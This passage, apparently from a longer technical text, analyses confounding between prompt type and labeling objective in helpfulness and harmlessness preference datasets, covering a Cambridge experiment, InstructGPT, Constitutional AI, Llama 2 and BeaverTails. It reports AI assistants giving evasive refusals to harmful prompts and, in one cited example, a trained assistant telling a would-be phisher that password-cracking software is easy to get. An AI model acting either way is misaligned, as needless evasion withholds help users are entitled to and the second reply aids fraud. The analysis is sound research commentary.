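A reward model that is given the objective behind each label can score every answer separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. But to learn how the two scores differ on burglary requests, it needs burglary requests labeled under both objectives. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, at the University of Cambridge, tested how much this matters in work presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2025. They took the relabeled data, in which the prompt no longer predicts the objective, and restored the link between the two in steps.

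### The causal diagram and its assumptions

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar treat each comparison as a small experiment in which the prompt and the two answers are the treatment and the label is the outcome. L(x, y, y′) is the label a person would give to prompt x with answers y and y′, whether or not they were ever shown that comparison. A reward model has to predict this label for comparisons the person never saw.

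In the paper's diagram, the labeling objective C affects both the prompt X and the label L. The prompt also affects the two answers, and the prompt and answers both affect the label. The prompt therefore affects the label directly, which is what a reward model should learn, but it is also a clue to the objective.

Three assumptions, all standard in causal inference, make the prediction possible.

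Consistency means that the recorded label is the one the person would give to that comparison whenever they saw it, or L = L(X, Y, Y′). It fails if the judgment depends on something outside the comparison, such as the order of the tasks or a change in what the question means. Anthropic's 2022 collection roughly satisfies consistency. There was a small violation when a late Slack message told some workers that they could count factual errors as harmful, because "more harmful" then meant different things to different people.

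Unconfoundedness means that, once we know the objective, the prompts and answers a labeler happened to see carry no further information about what that labeler would prefer:

L(x, y, y′) ⊥ (X, Y, Y′) | C,

where ⊥ means "is independent of". Anthropic's data break this if the reward model isn't told the objective. Telling it repairs most of the damage, and that is easy because the two halves come in separate files. Some confounding probably remains, because workers wrote their own prompts. A worker who finds insults especially offensive may both write more attacks about insults and judge them more harshly.

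The 2022 collection almost completely violates the overlap assumption, which requires some labels for both objectives on every type of prompt. Telling the model the objective does not fix this.

### Why naming the objective isn't enough

The earlier toy model based its score gap on f, how much more evasive one answer is than the other, and on the prompt type t (0 for benign, 1 for red-team). Adding the objective c, which is 0 for helpfulness and 1 for harmlessness, gives

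score gap = (w₀ + w₁t + w₂c) · f.

Suppose the labels require a gap of −f on benign prompts judged for helpfulness and +f on red-team prompts judged for harmlessness. The first condition gives w₀ = −1 and the second gives w₁ + w₂ = 2. Because t and c are always equal in the original design, its data don't determine w₁ and w₂ separately, and two very different rules fit equally well.

| Answer that scores higher | Rule that follows the prompt (w₁ = 2, w₂ = 0) | Rule that follows the objective (w₁ = 0, w₂ = 2) |
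|---|---|---|
| Benign prompt, helpfulness | Forthcoming | Forthcoming |
| Red-team prompt, harmlessness | Evasive | Evasive |
| Red-team prompt, helpfulness | Evasive | Forthcoming |
| Benign prompt, harmlessness | Forthcoming | Evasive |

The rules differ only in the last two rows, where the original data have almost no labels. A training method that keeps the weights small would end up halfway between the two rules, with w₁ = w₂ = 1. The score gap in both rows is then zero, so the model ranks neither option higher.

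Any data in the last two rows, even a few helpfulness labels on red-team prompts, would settle the choice between the two rules, though this might take a while if the labels are noisy.

### Turning the dial

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar controlled the link with ρ (rho), the probability that a prompt's type matches the labeler's objective. They call a training pair consistent if the two match, as when a labeler judges helpfulness on a benign prompt, and inconsistent if they don't. At ρ = 1.0 every pair is consistent, as in Anthropic's design. At ρ = 0.9 about one pair in ten is inconsistent, and at ρ = 0.5 the prompt type is independent of the objective. They built six training sets with ρ ranging from 0.5 to 1.0.

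They trained three kinds of reward model on each set, and all three were told the objective:

- The base model receives the objective as part of its input and produces one score.
- The multihead model turns the prompt and answer into an internal representation, a list of numbers that summarizes the text. It then has two output layers, or heads, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, and the objective determines which head to use.
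- The adversarial model has the same two heads, plus a term in training that removes information about the prompt type from the shared representation.

The adversarial term sets up a contest. A small classifier, the adversary, tries to identify the prompt type from the representation, while the rest of the model tries to predict preferences well and make the adversary fail. In a common form of this method, the shared layers minimize

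L(preferences) − λ · L(adversary),

where L(adversary) is the classifier's penalty for wrong guesses and λ sets how much weight the contest gets. If the adversary ends up guessing at random, the heads should have little information about the prompt type to work with. A helpfulness head would then have to apply roughly the same standard to all prompts.

The researchers tested every model separately on consistent and inconsistent pairs. The inconsistent pairs matter more, because a model that only recognizes prompt types can do well on a test that leaves them out.

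### Near chance at full confounding

At ρ = 1.0, the base model got 54.9% of the inconsistent pairs right, the multihead model 53.8% and the adversarial model 53.5%, compared with 50% for guessing. With labels as noisy as Anthropic's, even a perfect judge would score only about 75%, so the models achieved at most about a fifth of the possible improvement over guessing. Accuracy on these pairs rose as ρ fell and the training sets included more of them.

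The two-headed models help explain the failure. At ρ = 1.0, the helpfulness head trains only on benign prompts, so nothing in its training corrects a bad score on a red-team prompt. Giving each objective its own head separates the scores but adds no training data for the missing combinations of prompt type and objective.

The adversarial term helped most at ρ = 0.8 and 0.9, where a model can predict most labels from the prompt type and gains little by learning from the exceptions. Hiding the prompt type forces the model to find another rule, which it can learn from the 10% or 20% of pairs that are inconsistent. At ρ = 0.5 the prompt type doesn't predict the objective, so there is little confounding to remove.

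The gain vanished at ρ = 1.0. At that value there are no inconsistent pairs to learn from, so removing the prompt type relies on the assumption that people judge helpfulness on burglary requests by the same standard as on recipes. The standard may be different, which would fit Anthropic's instruction to reward polite refusals of highly inappropriate requests. The adversary may also have left some information about the prompt type in place.

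Incomplete removal is a known problem. *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (2018) used the same kind of adversarial training to hide attributes such as a writer's race from a text classifier. The adversary's success rate fell to around 50%, which looked like complete removal, but a new classifier trained afterward on the same representations did substantially better. Red-team prompts should be at least as hard to disguise, since Anthropic's simple detector could identify them from ten examples.

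Removing the prompt type may not be the right aim. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) examined methods that make data from two sources look alike so that a model trained on one will work on the other. It found that this requirement is often too strong, and that overlap is enough even if the two sources contain different proportions of each kind of example. For preference data, this means ρ doesn't have to be 0.5. A large enough dataset at ρ = 0.9 can support the same conclusions as one at ρ = 0.5, but no amount of data is enough at ρ = 1.0 without further assumptions.

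Kobalczyk and van der Schaar have therefore shown that a model can't learn from data of the original design how people would judge helpfulness on red-team prompts, even if it is given the objective. The information could still come from elsewhere. GPT-3.5 produced the missing labels from written instructions, presumably by drawing on what it had learned about helpfulness and harm in training. A developer with a strong enough language model can always predict the missing labels, but can't use Anthropic's comparisons to check the predictions.

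### What 55% leaves open about the conflict

It is tempting to turn 54.9% into a conflict rate. Suppose the base model ignored the objective, and always picked the settled answer under the objective that normally goes with the prompt. Let k be the share of inconsistent pairs on which the two objectives have opposite settled answers. If labelers depart from the settled answer 24.5% of the time, as in the earlier error model, the accuracy would be

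0.755(1 − k) + 0.245k = 0.755 − 0.51k.

An accuracy of 54.9% gives k ≈ 0.40, so the objectives would be opposed on about 40% of the pairs.

But a model that chooses at random on inconsistent pairs scores about 50% whatever the conflict rate, and so does the compromise rule in the toy model with w₁ = w₂ = 1. A model that has learned only a little about how to follow the objective could also reach 55% at any conflict rate. We can't tell from the accuracy alone which of these the base model was doing.

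The rise in accuracy as ρ fell is more informative. If the helpfulness and harmlessness labels always agreed apart from noise, a model that followed the prompt type would do about as well on inconsistent pairs as on consistent ones, and changing ρ would hardly matter. The labels on inconsistent pairs must therefore follow some pattern that a model doesn't learn from the consistent pairs. Real conflict between the objectives would create such a pattern, but the rise in accuracy doesn't show how common that conflict is.

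The figure of 54.9% also combines helpfulness on red-team prompts with harmlessness on benign prompts, where the labels may be close to arbitrary. If half the inconsistent test pairs were of the benign kind and nobody could predict them, an overall figure of 55% would mean 60% on the red-team pairs, which is still poor but further from guessing.

The appendix gives every model's accuracy at each value of ρ but doesn't report how often the two objectives agree. The experiment was designed to show the effect of confounding, which doesn't require this rate, but without it the results can't settle how much helpfulness and harmlessness conflict.

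### A change of labeler along with the objective

People labeled the consistent pairs and GPT-3.5 labeled the inconsistent ones, so changing ρ also changes the source of the training labels. At ρ = 1.0 the models learned only from human labels, but the inconsistent test pairs measure their agreement with GPT-3.5.

Some of the improvement could therefore come from learning GPT-3.5's preferences. For instance, if GPT-3.5 favors longer answers more than Anthropic's workers did, a model trained at ρ = 0.5 can learn that preference, but a model trained at ρ = 1.0 can't. The resulting improvement would look the same as a benefit from overlap.

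This makes the size of the improvement uncertain, but it doesn't affect the main conclusion. The argument that w₁ and w₂ can't be separated when the prompt type and objective always match would hold even if every label came from the same person.

### Correcting confounded data afterward

Collecting new labels is expensive, so several groups have tried to correct existing data by calculation. Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency (2024), in *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem*, had already argued for treating this kind of training as a causal problem. They used individual texts, each with a numerical measure of the reader's response, rather than pairs.

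One standard correction gives more weight to rare combinations. In a dataset with ρ = 0.9, an inconsistent pair would get a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5 and a consistent pair 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56, so that each kind carries half the total weight. This adds noise, because a few pairs now have a large effect on the result. A common measure of this is the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², where w is each pair's weight. As a share of the actual sample, it equals 4ρ(1 − ρ) here, which is 36% at ρ = 0.9 and about 4% at ρ = 0.99. At ρ = 1.0 it is zero, and the method can't be used because there are no inconsistent pairs to reweight.

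*CausalRM*, a method from March 2026, uses weights of this kind for a different problem, which is that users of a product choose which answers to rate. It weights each rating by the probability that a user would give one, and it also models mistakes in the ratings. Its reported gains are large, including a 49.2% improvement on WildGuardMix, a safety test. These weights correct for who responds, but they can't supply judgments on a question that raters were never asked.

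The most direct follow-up concerns Anthropic's dataset itself. Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, name the task mode, helpful or harmless, as the confounder. They criticize the Cambridge work for relying on changes to the data without offering a concrete correction that scales. Their own correction is the backdoor adjustment, which averages over the confounder u:

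p(L | do(x, y, y′)) = Σᵤ p(L | x, y, y′, u) · p(u).

The "do" means a researcher sets the prompt and answers instead of letting the objective influence them. Le and colleagues give each of the two modes a weight of one half. For a burglary prompt, the formula therefore includes the probability of each label if the labeler had been judging helpfulness. Anthropic never collected such labels, so that term is undefined, and the paper doesn't discuss overlap between the prompts used for the two objectives.

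Le and colleagues insert each mode into the prompt in turn and train on the original label both times. If a harmlessness labeler preferred refusing to help a burglar, the assistant is trained as if a helpfulness labeler had preferred it too. This fills the empty cells by assuming a conflict rate of zero. A developer might want an assistant that refuses in both modes, but this training can't show what helpfulness labelers would have chosen.

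The results are also modest on Anthropic's data. Accuracy on held-out preferences rose from 57.4% to 58.2% for the smallest of three assistants, from 58.2% to 60.2% for the next, and from 60.2% to 62.9% for the largest. All these figures are multiples of 1/256, which suggests a test set of 256 pairs. If so, the gains are 2, 5 and 7 pairs, and each accuracy has a standard error of about 3 points.

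Le and colleagues also had a language model compare the assistants' replies with the chosen answers in the dataset and judge only which was more helpful. In one published example, a user planning phishing scams asks whether password-cracking software is easy to use. The causally trained assistant says it is and adds that the software is available online, and the judging model counts the reply as a win. The training method is meant to account for both helpfulness and harmlessness, but here it gets credit for helpfulness with a reply that harmlessness labelers would probably reject.

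*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) is closer to the Cambridge team's adversarial model. It splits the representation of an answer into a part that should determine the reward and a part that shouldn't, and uses an adversary to keep the two separate. Assistants trained with it did well on both Anthropic's helpful prompts and its harmless ones. But the paper reports a single win rate for each set of prompts, so the results can't show whether the two objectives favor different answers to the same prompt.

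### Assigning the question at random

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend changing how developers collect the data. The most direct remedy would be to have labelers draw prompts from a shared pool and to choose at random whether they judge helpfulness or harmlessness. The objective would then no longer influence which prompts they judge. Randomly assigning people to the two questions would also address the differences between Anthropic's groups of workers.

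A fixed pool of prompts would lose some of the inventiveness of Anthropic's workers, who made up their attacks during live conversations. One solution is to keep the live attacks and have other people judge the helpfulness of a random sample of the resulting pairs. Harmlessness labelers should also be able to answer "no difference" when two responses are equally harmless, such as two bread recipes, so that they don't have to invent a preference.

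A small random sample would in principle be enough to train on, but measuring the conflict takes more labels. Suppose people judge each of 1,000 randomly chosen pairs once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and the labels differ on 45% of them, as in the earlier example. We would then estimate that about 31% of the pairs have opposed settled answers, with a 95% margin of error of about 12 points. The margin is that wide because correcting for noise magnifies the sampling error almost fourfold. With 10,000 pairs, it would be about 4 points. Both margins assume that we know the noise rate exactly, so a real study would also need people to judge some pairs twice under the same objective.

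Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also suggest targeted interventions, in which researchers choose the comparisons themselves. A researcher could show labelers two refusals to the same burglar that differ only in whether they give a reason, to see whether the explanation matters to them.

They also suggest asking labelers for their reasons. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* tried this in a setting where people compare agents' behavior. Its method uses each written reason to pick out the features that should count, and it improved reward accuracy by up to 1.5 times when conditions changed after training. Reasons would help with Anthropic's pairs too, because "it refuses" and "it doesn't give him a way in" suggest different rules. But we still wouldn't know what someone judging helpfulness would have said.

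Siththaranjan and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to explain its reasoning before choosing an answer, so the reasons for some of the missing judgments may already be on record. If they kept those explanations, a sample from the benign prompts would show how often GPT-3.5 found no harm in either answer and picked one anyway.

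## Changing what labelers are told: InstructGPT, Constitutional AI and Llama 2

The Cambridge experiment kept the questions fixed and varied which prompts were paired with each one. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have each varied the instructions to labelers instead. They were building products, so other things changed at the same time, but their papers give some idea of how much a measured conflict depends on what labelers are told.

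### Two orders of priority at OpenAI

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Labelers ranked four to nine answers to each prompt from best to worst, rather than judging helpfulness and harmlessness separately, and OpenAI told them which aim to put first when the two conflicted. Most of the prompts came from customers trying out OpenAI's models, so the data had no red-team half.

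InstructGPT's labelers put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness when labeling training data, but put truthfulness and harmlessness first when judging the finished models, because the researchers said this was "what we really care about". The researchers explained that putting harmlessness first in training would have meant making difficult design decisions, such as which requests the model should refuse. They also worried that a model trained to refuse might turn down innocuous requests.

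Even the final instructions didn't set a strict order of priority. Labelers were supposed to favor an answer that was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, unless the task involved something high-stakes, such as medical advice or a loan application. For borderline cases, the instructions suggested asking which answer the labeler would rather get from a customer assistant. Each labeler therefore used their own judgment to settle any conflict, and the ranking records only the outcome.

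OpenAI drew the prompts at both stages from similar customers, but its labelers applied the two orders of priority to different answers, so nobody can compare the rankings pair by pair. If the same labelers had ranked the same answers under both orders, the share of pairs whose ranking flipped, after allowing for noise, would have shown how often helpfulness conflicts with the other two aims on identical prompts.

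The switch instead created a mismatch between what the model learned and how labelers graded it. If a user asks for a cruel joke about a coworker, a model that writes a good one should do well under the training instructions and badly under the final ones. Someone who saw only the two results might conclude that training for helpfulness had damaged harmlessness, even though the results differed because the labelers' instructions had changed.

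Giving harmlessness higher priority probably had little effect on OpenAI's prompts. Labelers marked 6.9% of the reward model's training prompts as sensitive, so even if the change had reversed every ranking on those prompts, it would have affected only about 7% of the comparisons, assuming sensitive prompts had a typical number of answers. Giving truthfulness higher priority could have affected many more. Under the final instructions, labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3, the model OpenAI had started from, 85% of the time.

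A conflict was easier to see on prompts chosen to elicit it. Ouyang and colleagues gave three large models sentence openings, many of them toxic, and had labelers rate each continuation for toxicity and plausibility. The model trained only to imitate human-written answers was the least toxic, but its continuations were the least plausible and the least preferred. The researchers suspected that it was producing very short or degenerate text. Unmatched prompts can't explain this result, because labelers gave both ratings to the same outputs. But it resembles the evasive answers in Anthropic's data, since a model can avoid toxicity by writing almost nothing useful.

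OpenAI's labels were also less noisy than Anthropic's. Its training labelers agreed about 73% of the time, compared with 63% for Anthropic's researchers and workers. A separate OpenAI group that skipped the screening test agreed 77% of the time, so careful screening doesn't seem to be the reason. Detailed instructions may have helped, or ordinary customer prompts may be easier to judge. In the error model used earlier, lowering the noise from 37% to 27% makes the same amount of conflict stand out about 1.8 times as much.

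### Anthropic's rule against evasive answers

Anthropic changed a narrower part of the instructions. In *Constitutional AI* (December 2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues set out to train an assistant that would refuse harmful requests but always explain why. They said their earlier assistant was evasive because crowdworkers had rewarded evasive replies to harmful prompts.

Constitutional AI replaced human harmlessness labels with a language model's judgments. An assistant trained only for helpfulness answered red-team prompts, criticized its own answers and rewrote them, and the researchers trained a new assistant on the rewritten versions. A language model then compared pairs of the new assistant's answers using one of 16 written principles, the "constitution". One principle covers more than avoiding harm, because it combines the question of which response is less harmful with an instruction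 to choose what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely say.

The harmlessness comparisons still used red-team prompts, 42,496 written by people and another 140,335 written by a language model in imitation of them. The 135,296 helpfulness comparisons still came from people judging separate prompts. Any change in the results therefore can't come from better overlap between prompts and objectives.

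Anthropic also changed how crowdworkers compared the finished assistants. In the earlier tests, workers chose the more harmless reply. Anthropic now told them that if two replies were similarly harmless, they should prefer one that engaged thoughtfully and explained its objection over an evasive one.

The researchers turned the workers' choices into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. On the usual scale, a lead of Δ points corresponds to a winning probability of

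P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−Δ/400)).

Constitutional AI reports that the harmlessness gap between the helpful-only assistant and the one trained for both aims was much smaller than in the team's April paper. It plots the scores but gives no number for the change. Subtracting one paper's scores from the other's wouldn't mean much, since only differences between models in the same set of comparisons are meaningful.

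In their view, penalizing evasiveness raised the helpful-only assistant's harmlessness score and lowered that of the assistant trained for both aims. For example, suppose workers compare the two assistants on 100 red-team prompts. On 40 of them, the helpful-only assistant gives a harmful reply and loses. On the other 60, neither reply is harmful, but on 40 of those the assistant trained for both aims is evasive while the helpful-only one engages.

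If workers choose at random when neither reply is harmful, the assistant trained for both aims wins 40 + 30 = 70 comparisons, a lead of 147 Elo points. Under the new instruction, it loses the 40 of those 60 harmless comparisons in which it is evasive and splits the other 20. It then wins 40 + 10 = 50 comparisons and its lead falls to zero, even though the helpful-only assistant still gives harmful replies to 40 prompts and the other assistant gives none.

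The two papers differ in other ways, any of which could also have narrowed the gap. By the later paper, Anthropic had moved from Mechanical Turk and Upwork to workers from a company called Surge AI, improved its underlying language models, and dropped the step in which models first learned to imitate sample dialogues.

Following one assistant through training gives better evidence. The harmlessness Elo score of the assistant trained to be both helpful and harmless fell late in training. The researchers suspected that it was growing more evasive and that workers were marking it down for this. They also measured harm with a model that predicted how successful a red-teamer would rate an attack, from 0 to 4. On 64 selected red-team prompts, with 256 replies to each, the same assistant became steadily less harmful by this measure.

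A canned refusal counts as a failed attack, so evasive answers don't worsen the score on the second measure. That makes the instruction the most likely cause of the falling Elo score. This isn't proof, because the two measures used different prompts and the researchers warn that the 0-to-4 scores may be poorly calibrated. But a change in workers or base models between the two papers can't explain the fall, because both measures describe the same training run.

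The new rule put the older type of assistant at a disadvantage. Its reward model was trained on comparisons collected when workers still favored evasive replies, and the new instruction applied only to the final tests. As with InstructGPT, labelers graded the model by a different standard from the one used to train it. The constitutional assistant, which was "virtually never evasive", had been trained to a standard much closer to the new one. This probably explains part of its advantage in harmlessness at a given level of helpfulness, though the 0-to-4 measure also showed it becoming less harmful during training.

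Some trade-off remained even after evasive answers had mostly disappeared. The assistant trained on a language model's choices of the less harmful answer seemed slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful when that model reasoned step by step before choosing.

### The same revised answers under two reward models

Anthropic also scored the helpful-only assistant's original replies to red-team prompts, and up to four revisions of each, for both helpfulness and harmlessness. It used three 52-billion-parameter reward models, one trained on human comparisons of harmlessness, one on comparisons of helpfulness, and one on a mixture of the two.

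The average harmlessness score rose with every revision, while the average helpfulness score fell. Both scores were for the same answers to the same prompts, so this is a conflict on matched prompts.

The examples make this pattern plausible. In one, a user asks for help breaking into a neighbor's Wi-Fi, and the assistant recommends an invented app. In the revision, the assistant calls this an invasion of privacy and strongly advises against it, so the user doesn't get the access they wanted. Evasiveness can't be the main reason the helpfulness score falls, because *Constitutional AI* describes the revised answers as rarely evasive.

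The scoring models are a weaker part of the comparison because they were trained on different prompts, even though they scored answers to the same ones. The helpfulness model may have learned from ordinary requests to give refusals low scores. A person following Anthropic's helpfulness instructions, which favored polite refusals, might have scored the revised Wi-Fi answer *higher*.

The mixed model's scores also rose with each revision, so on their own they gave no sign of the conflict.

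Some of the rise in the harmlessness score may not reflect less harm. Constitutional AI reports that the first revision almost always removed most of the harmful content, while later ones had a less obvious benefit. In a published example about stealing from a grocery store, the first revision already condemns theft and suggests food banks. The third adds little except "Please do not commit a crime." A scorer trained on red-team data might reward that extra disapproval. The paper advises caution because reward-model scores become less reliable at high values.

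Average scores don't give a conflict rate, either. The helpfulness average would fall if every revision were slightly less helpful, or if a few were much less helpful and the rest unchanged. With both scores for every answer, the researchers could have counted how often a revision raised one score and lowered the other. That count would have been more useful here than the averages, although the scorers' biases would have affected it too.

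### How Meta selected its safety pairs

*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes a much larger collection of more than 1.4 million comparisons, gathered for Meta's chat models. Like Anthropic, Meta collected helpfulness and safety judgments separately. For both kinds of judgment, annotators wrote a prompt, chose between two answers and recorded how strongly they preferred the one they chose. For safety, they wrote prompts intended to provoke unsafe behavior and picked the safer answer, so the type of prompt was again linked to the quality being judged.

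Meta's guidelines said that the model should respond to a dangerous prompt by dealing with any immediate danger, explaining the risks and then offering further information if possible. This was closer to Anthropic's "hostage negotiator" than to a flat refusal. When annotators wrote example answers themselves, Meta told them to put harmlessness ahead of helpfulness whenever a prompt could lead to a problematic answer. OpenAI had put helpfulness first for its training data.

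Annotators in the safety collection also recorded whether each answer was safe. Meta used these labels to sort the pairs into groups and reported, for each group, how often its safety reward model gave the higher score to the answer annotators chose.

| Safety of the two answers | Share of safety data | Safety reward model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen answer safe, other unsafe | 18% | 94.3% |
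| Both safe | 47% | 56.9% |
| Both unsafe | 35% | 59.9% |
| Chosen answer unsafe, other safe | Excluded | – |

Touvron and colleagues left out pairs in which the annotator had chosen an unsafe answer over a safe one, "as we believe safer responses will also be better/preferred by humans". That belief may often be right, but the remaining data can't be used to test it, because in every remaining pair with exactly one safe answer, the annotator chose the safe one.

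In every 1,000 pairs of the final safety data, annotators preferred a safe answer to an unsafe one in 180. If Meta had dropped 20 pairs in which they preferred the unsafe answer, they would originally have preferred it in 20 of 200 pairs with one safe and one unsafe answer, or 10%. If Meta had dropped 180, the figure would be 180 of 360, or 50%. The final data would look the same in both cases, and the paper doesn't give the number dropped.

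The true number of excluded pairs may have been small. Annotators were supposed to choose the safest answer, so choosing one that they had also marked as unsafe would often have been a mistake. The rule would then have removed more labeling errors than real conflicts between helpfulness and harmlessness. But Meta justified the rule with a claim about what people generally prefer, and the excluded pairs are the most informative evidence on that claim. They would include, for example, any case where a person preferred a working burglary plan to a safe refusal.

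The exclusion also inflates the 94.3% accuracy figure. Some of the remaining pairs are easy because one answer is plainly unsafe. When an annotator mislabeled such a pair, it was usually excluded, so the test has few wrong labels that would lower a good model's score.

Some evidence suggests that Meta's safety labels were less opposed to helpfulness than Anthropic's. SteamSHP-XL, an outside reward model that predicted 66.8% of Anthropic's helpfulness labels, got only 34.2% of Anthropic's harmlessness pairs right but 43.8% of Meta's safety pairs. Meta's pairs are harder to predict, since Meta's own safety model scored 64.5% on them and 74.7% on Anthropic's, but this does not seem to explain the whole difference. On Anthropic's data, SteamSHP-XL was 16 points below chance and Meta's model was 25 points above it, while on Meta's data they were 6 points below and 14.5 points above. The remaining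 difference could have come from the selection rule, the guidelines that favored engaged answers, or better answers from newer models.

Even with these pairs removed, Meta's helpfulness and safety reward models sometimes gave the same answer to a safety prompt very different scores. An explanation of how fraudsters set up a Ponzi scheme scored 0.98 for helpfulness and 0.21 for safety, while a refusal to help sell customers cars that don't run scored 0.20 for helpfulness and 0.95 for safety. Meta picked these examples to illustrate the tension between the two goals, so they aren't evidence of how common it is. But its helpfulness model had also trained on some of the safety data, so unfamiliarity with refusals is a less convincing explanation here than it was for Anthropic's helpfulness model.

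When Meta trained its assistant by reinforcement learning, it settled such disagreements with a fixed rule. With S as the safety score and H as the helpfulness score of answer A to prompt x, the reward was based on

R(x, A) = S(x, A) if x is tagged as a safety prompt or S(x, A) < 0.15, and H(x, A) otherwise.

The helpfulness score has no influence on the reward for a tagged prompt. Anthropic's researchers had suspected their own models of learning to sort prompts by type, and Meta built that sorting directly into the reward. A model can therefore earn a high reward on tagged prompts even where helpfulness and harmlessness conflict.

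### Redefining "harmless"

*Constitutional AI* calls evasive responses "completely harmless". If so, an evasive refusal and an explained refusal are equally harmless, and the instruction to prefer the explained one needs a different justification. The paper gives two reasons, that a safe assistant should be open about its reasoning and that engaged answers are more compatible with helpfulness. The instruction therefore makes the harmlessness label partly a measure of helpfulness.

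Changing the labelers' instructions can lower the conflict rate without changing any answers. Suppose a dataset has 100 red-team pairs. In 50, one answer gives a burglary plan and the other refuses and explains why. In the other 50, one answer is "I can't answer that" and the other refuses but offers the user real help. Helpfulness labelers prefer the plan in the first group and the offer of help in the second. If harmlessness labelers favor evasive answers, they choose "I can't answer that" in the second group and disagree with the helpfulness labelers on all 100 pairs. If they are told to prefer engaged answers when harm is equal, they disagree on only the first 50.

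The conflict rate has halved, but it is just as hard as before to satisfy the burglar's request safely. The whole drop comes from pairs in which neither answer helped with a burglary.

For most refusals, it seems right to say that the old labels were wrong and the new instruction corrected them. If harmless just means causing no harm, workers should not have given extra credit for saying nothing, and most of the 50 disagreements about refusals were not a conflict between the two aims. But a worker might sincerely think that a long explanation is slightly riskier than silence, because it discusses the crime or might offend the user. In that case, the instruction overrides a real, if minor, judgment about harm.

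Judgments of helpfulness can come to include harmlessness in the same way. Meta's human evaluators judged which answers to ordinary prompts were better, meaning "helpful while also being safe and honest", and Anthropic's original helpfulness instructions also took harm into account. If each question includes more and more of the other's criteria, both eventually become the question of which answer is better overall. The two sets of labels would then differ only through noise, and the measured conflict would be zero however many prompts requested help with something harmful. A developer may be content with that, since an assistant needs one good overall judgment, but the labels would be useless for finding out how often being helpful requires doing harm.

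A researcher could distinguish a new definition of harmlessness from a real change by having the same workers judge the same pairs under the old and new instructions, and letting them rate two answers "equally harmless". On pairs where one answer is clearly more harmful, the rule about evasiveness shouldn't affect the choice. If the conflict rate also falls on these pairs, workers have started accepting some harm in exchange for a more engaging answer.

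## Labeling the same answers twice: BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF

None of these collections includes separate human judgments of helpfulness and harm for the same two answers. Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) at Peking University collected both for each of the 361,903 comparisons they released in *BeaverTails*. They took their questions from Anthropic's red-team conversations and a Chinese set of safety prompts, and had Alpaca-7B, a small open model, write several answers to each.

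Each answer responds only to the opening question of a conversation, so none follows earlier turns that had already gone wrong. Because both labels share the same prompt, answers and labeler, a researcher can measure the conflict rate directly.

### How workers labeled each answer

A worker first read a question with one answer and checked the pair against 14 categories of harm, from hate speech to animal abuse. The answer counted as safe only if the exchange posed no risk in any category, so a good reply to a vicious question could still be labeled safe.

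Workers then saw several answers to one question, with their safety labels, and ranked them twice. In the harmlessness ranking, a safe answer always had to come above an unsafe one. Among safe answers, the guidelines favored those that gave advice, facts or legal grounds over a bare refusal, a preference similar to Anthropic's rule against evasive answers.

Workers ranking answers for helpfulness had to ignore both safety and correctness. Under the guidelines, "law, morality, human nature, etc., are not important", and a more detailed and workable crime plan counted as more helpful.

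The guidelines that favor refusals with advice should lower the conflict rate, as in the earlier example of Anthropic's rule, while the guidelines that reward workable crime plans should raise it.

At first workers did the whole task in one step. They and the researchers disagreed so often about what a harmless answer to a harmful question looks like that much of the ranking data was unusable. Splitting the task in two raised agreement in quality checks by about 15%. Even then, two workers agreed on 82% of the safe-or-unsafe labels but on only 62% of the helpfulness comparisons and 61% of the harmlessness comparisons. Anthropic's labelers agreed about as often on comparisons.

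The answers in BeaverTails seem better than those in Anthropic's red-team data. Chehbouni and colleagues ran a classifier over the harmless BeaverTails conversations and found that 19% were unhelpful. In their reading of Anthropic's winning answers, 79% of the harmless ones were unhelpful. Human readers produced the second figure, but the gap is too large for the difference in method to explain much of it.

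### A conflict rate slightly above one half

*Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found conflicts in 53.83% of BeaverTails pairs. This figure is an average over every type of harm and every combination of safe and unsafe answers.

They take it as a sign of strong conflict, but unrelated rankings also differ on half of all pairs. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) uses nearly the same measure, the share of answer pairs that two reward models put in the same order, and describes objectives that agree on close to 50% as barely conflicting. The BeaverTails labels agree on 46%, only a few points less.

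Both descriptions are defensible. If two goals are unrelated, choosing answers for one doesn't on average make the other worse, so training for one need not damage the other. But a developer who must pick a winner for each pair still has to choose between the goals in half of them.

Noise works differently here than in the earlier example, where labelers disagreed on 45% of pairs. Let e₁ and e₂ be the chances that a helpfulness label and a harmlessness label depart from the settled answer, and let c again be the share of pairs with opposed settled answers. If the errors are independent,

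observed rate − 0.5 = (1 − 2e₁)(1 − 2e₂)(c − 0.5).

Independent errors pull the observed rate toward 50%, so the true rate must be at least 54%. With the agreement figures from BeaverTails, e₁ is about 0.25 and e₂ about 0.27, so c is about 66%. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) reports agreement of 69% and 67% for the same kind of labels, which would make c about 61%.

The errors probably aren't independent, though, since one worker produced both rankings. Li and colleagues also counted conflicts in HelpSteer, which rates answers on qualities such as correctness and verbosity. With three qualities, at least two of them conflicted on only 12% of pairs. Independent errors as frequent as those in BeaverTails would alone have produced far more conflicts. Ties may account for some of the gap, but workers who misjudge an answer often seem to misjudge it on every scale. If every error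 in BeaverTails flipped both labels, c would be exactly the observed 54%. So the settled answers are probably opposed on between 54% and 66% of pairs.

### Which pairs conflict

An average near one half may combine pairs on which the labels nearly always conflict with pairs on which they usually agree. Two cases from the group's next dataset suggest that whether the labels conflict depends on more than whether one answer is safe and the other unsafe.

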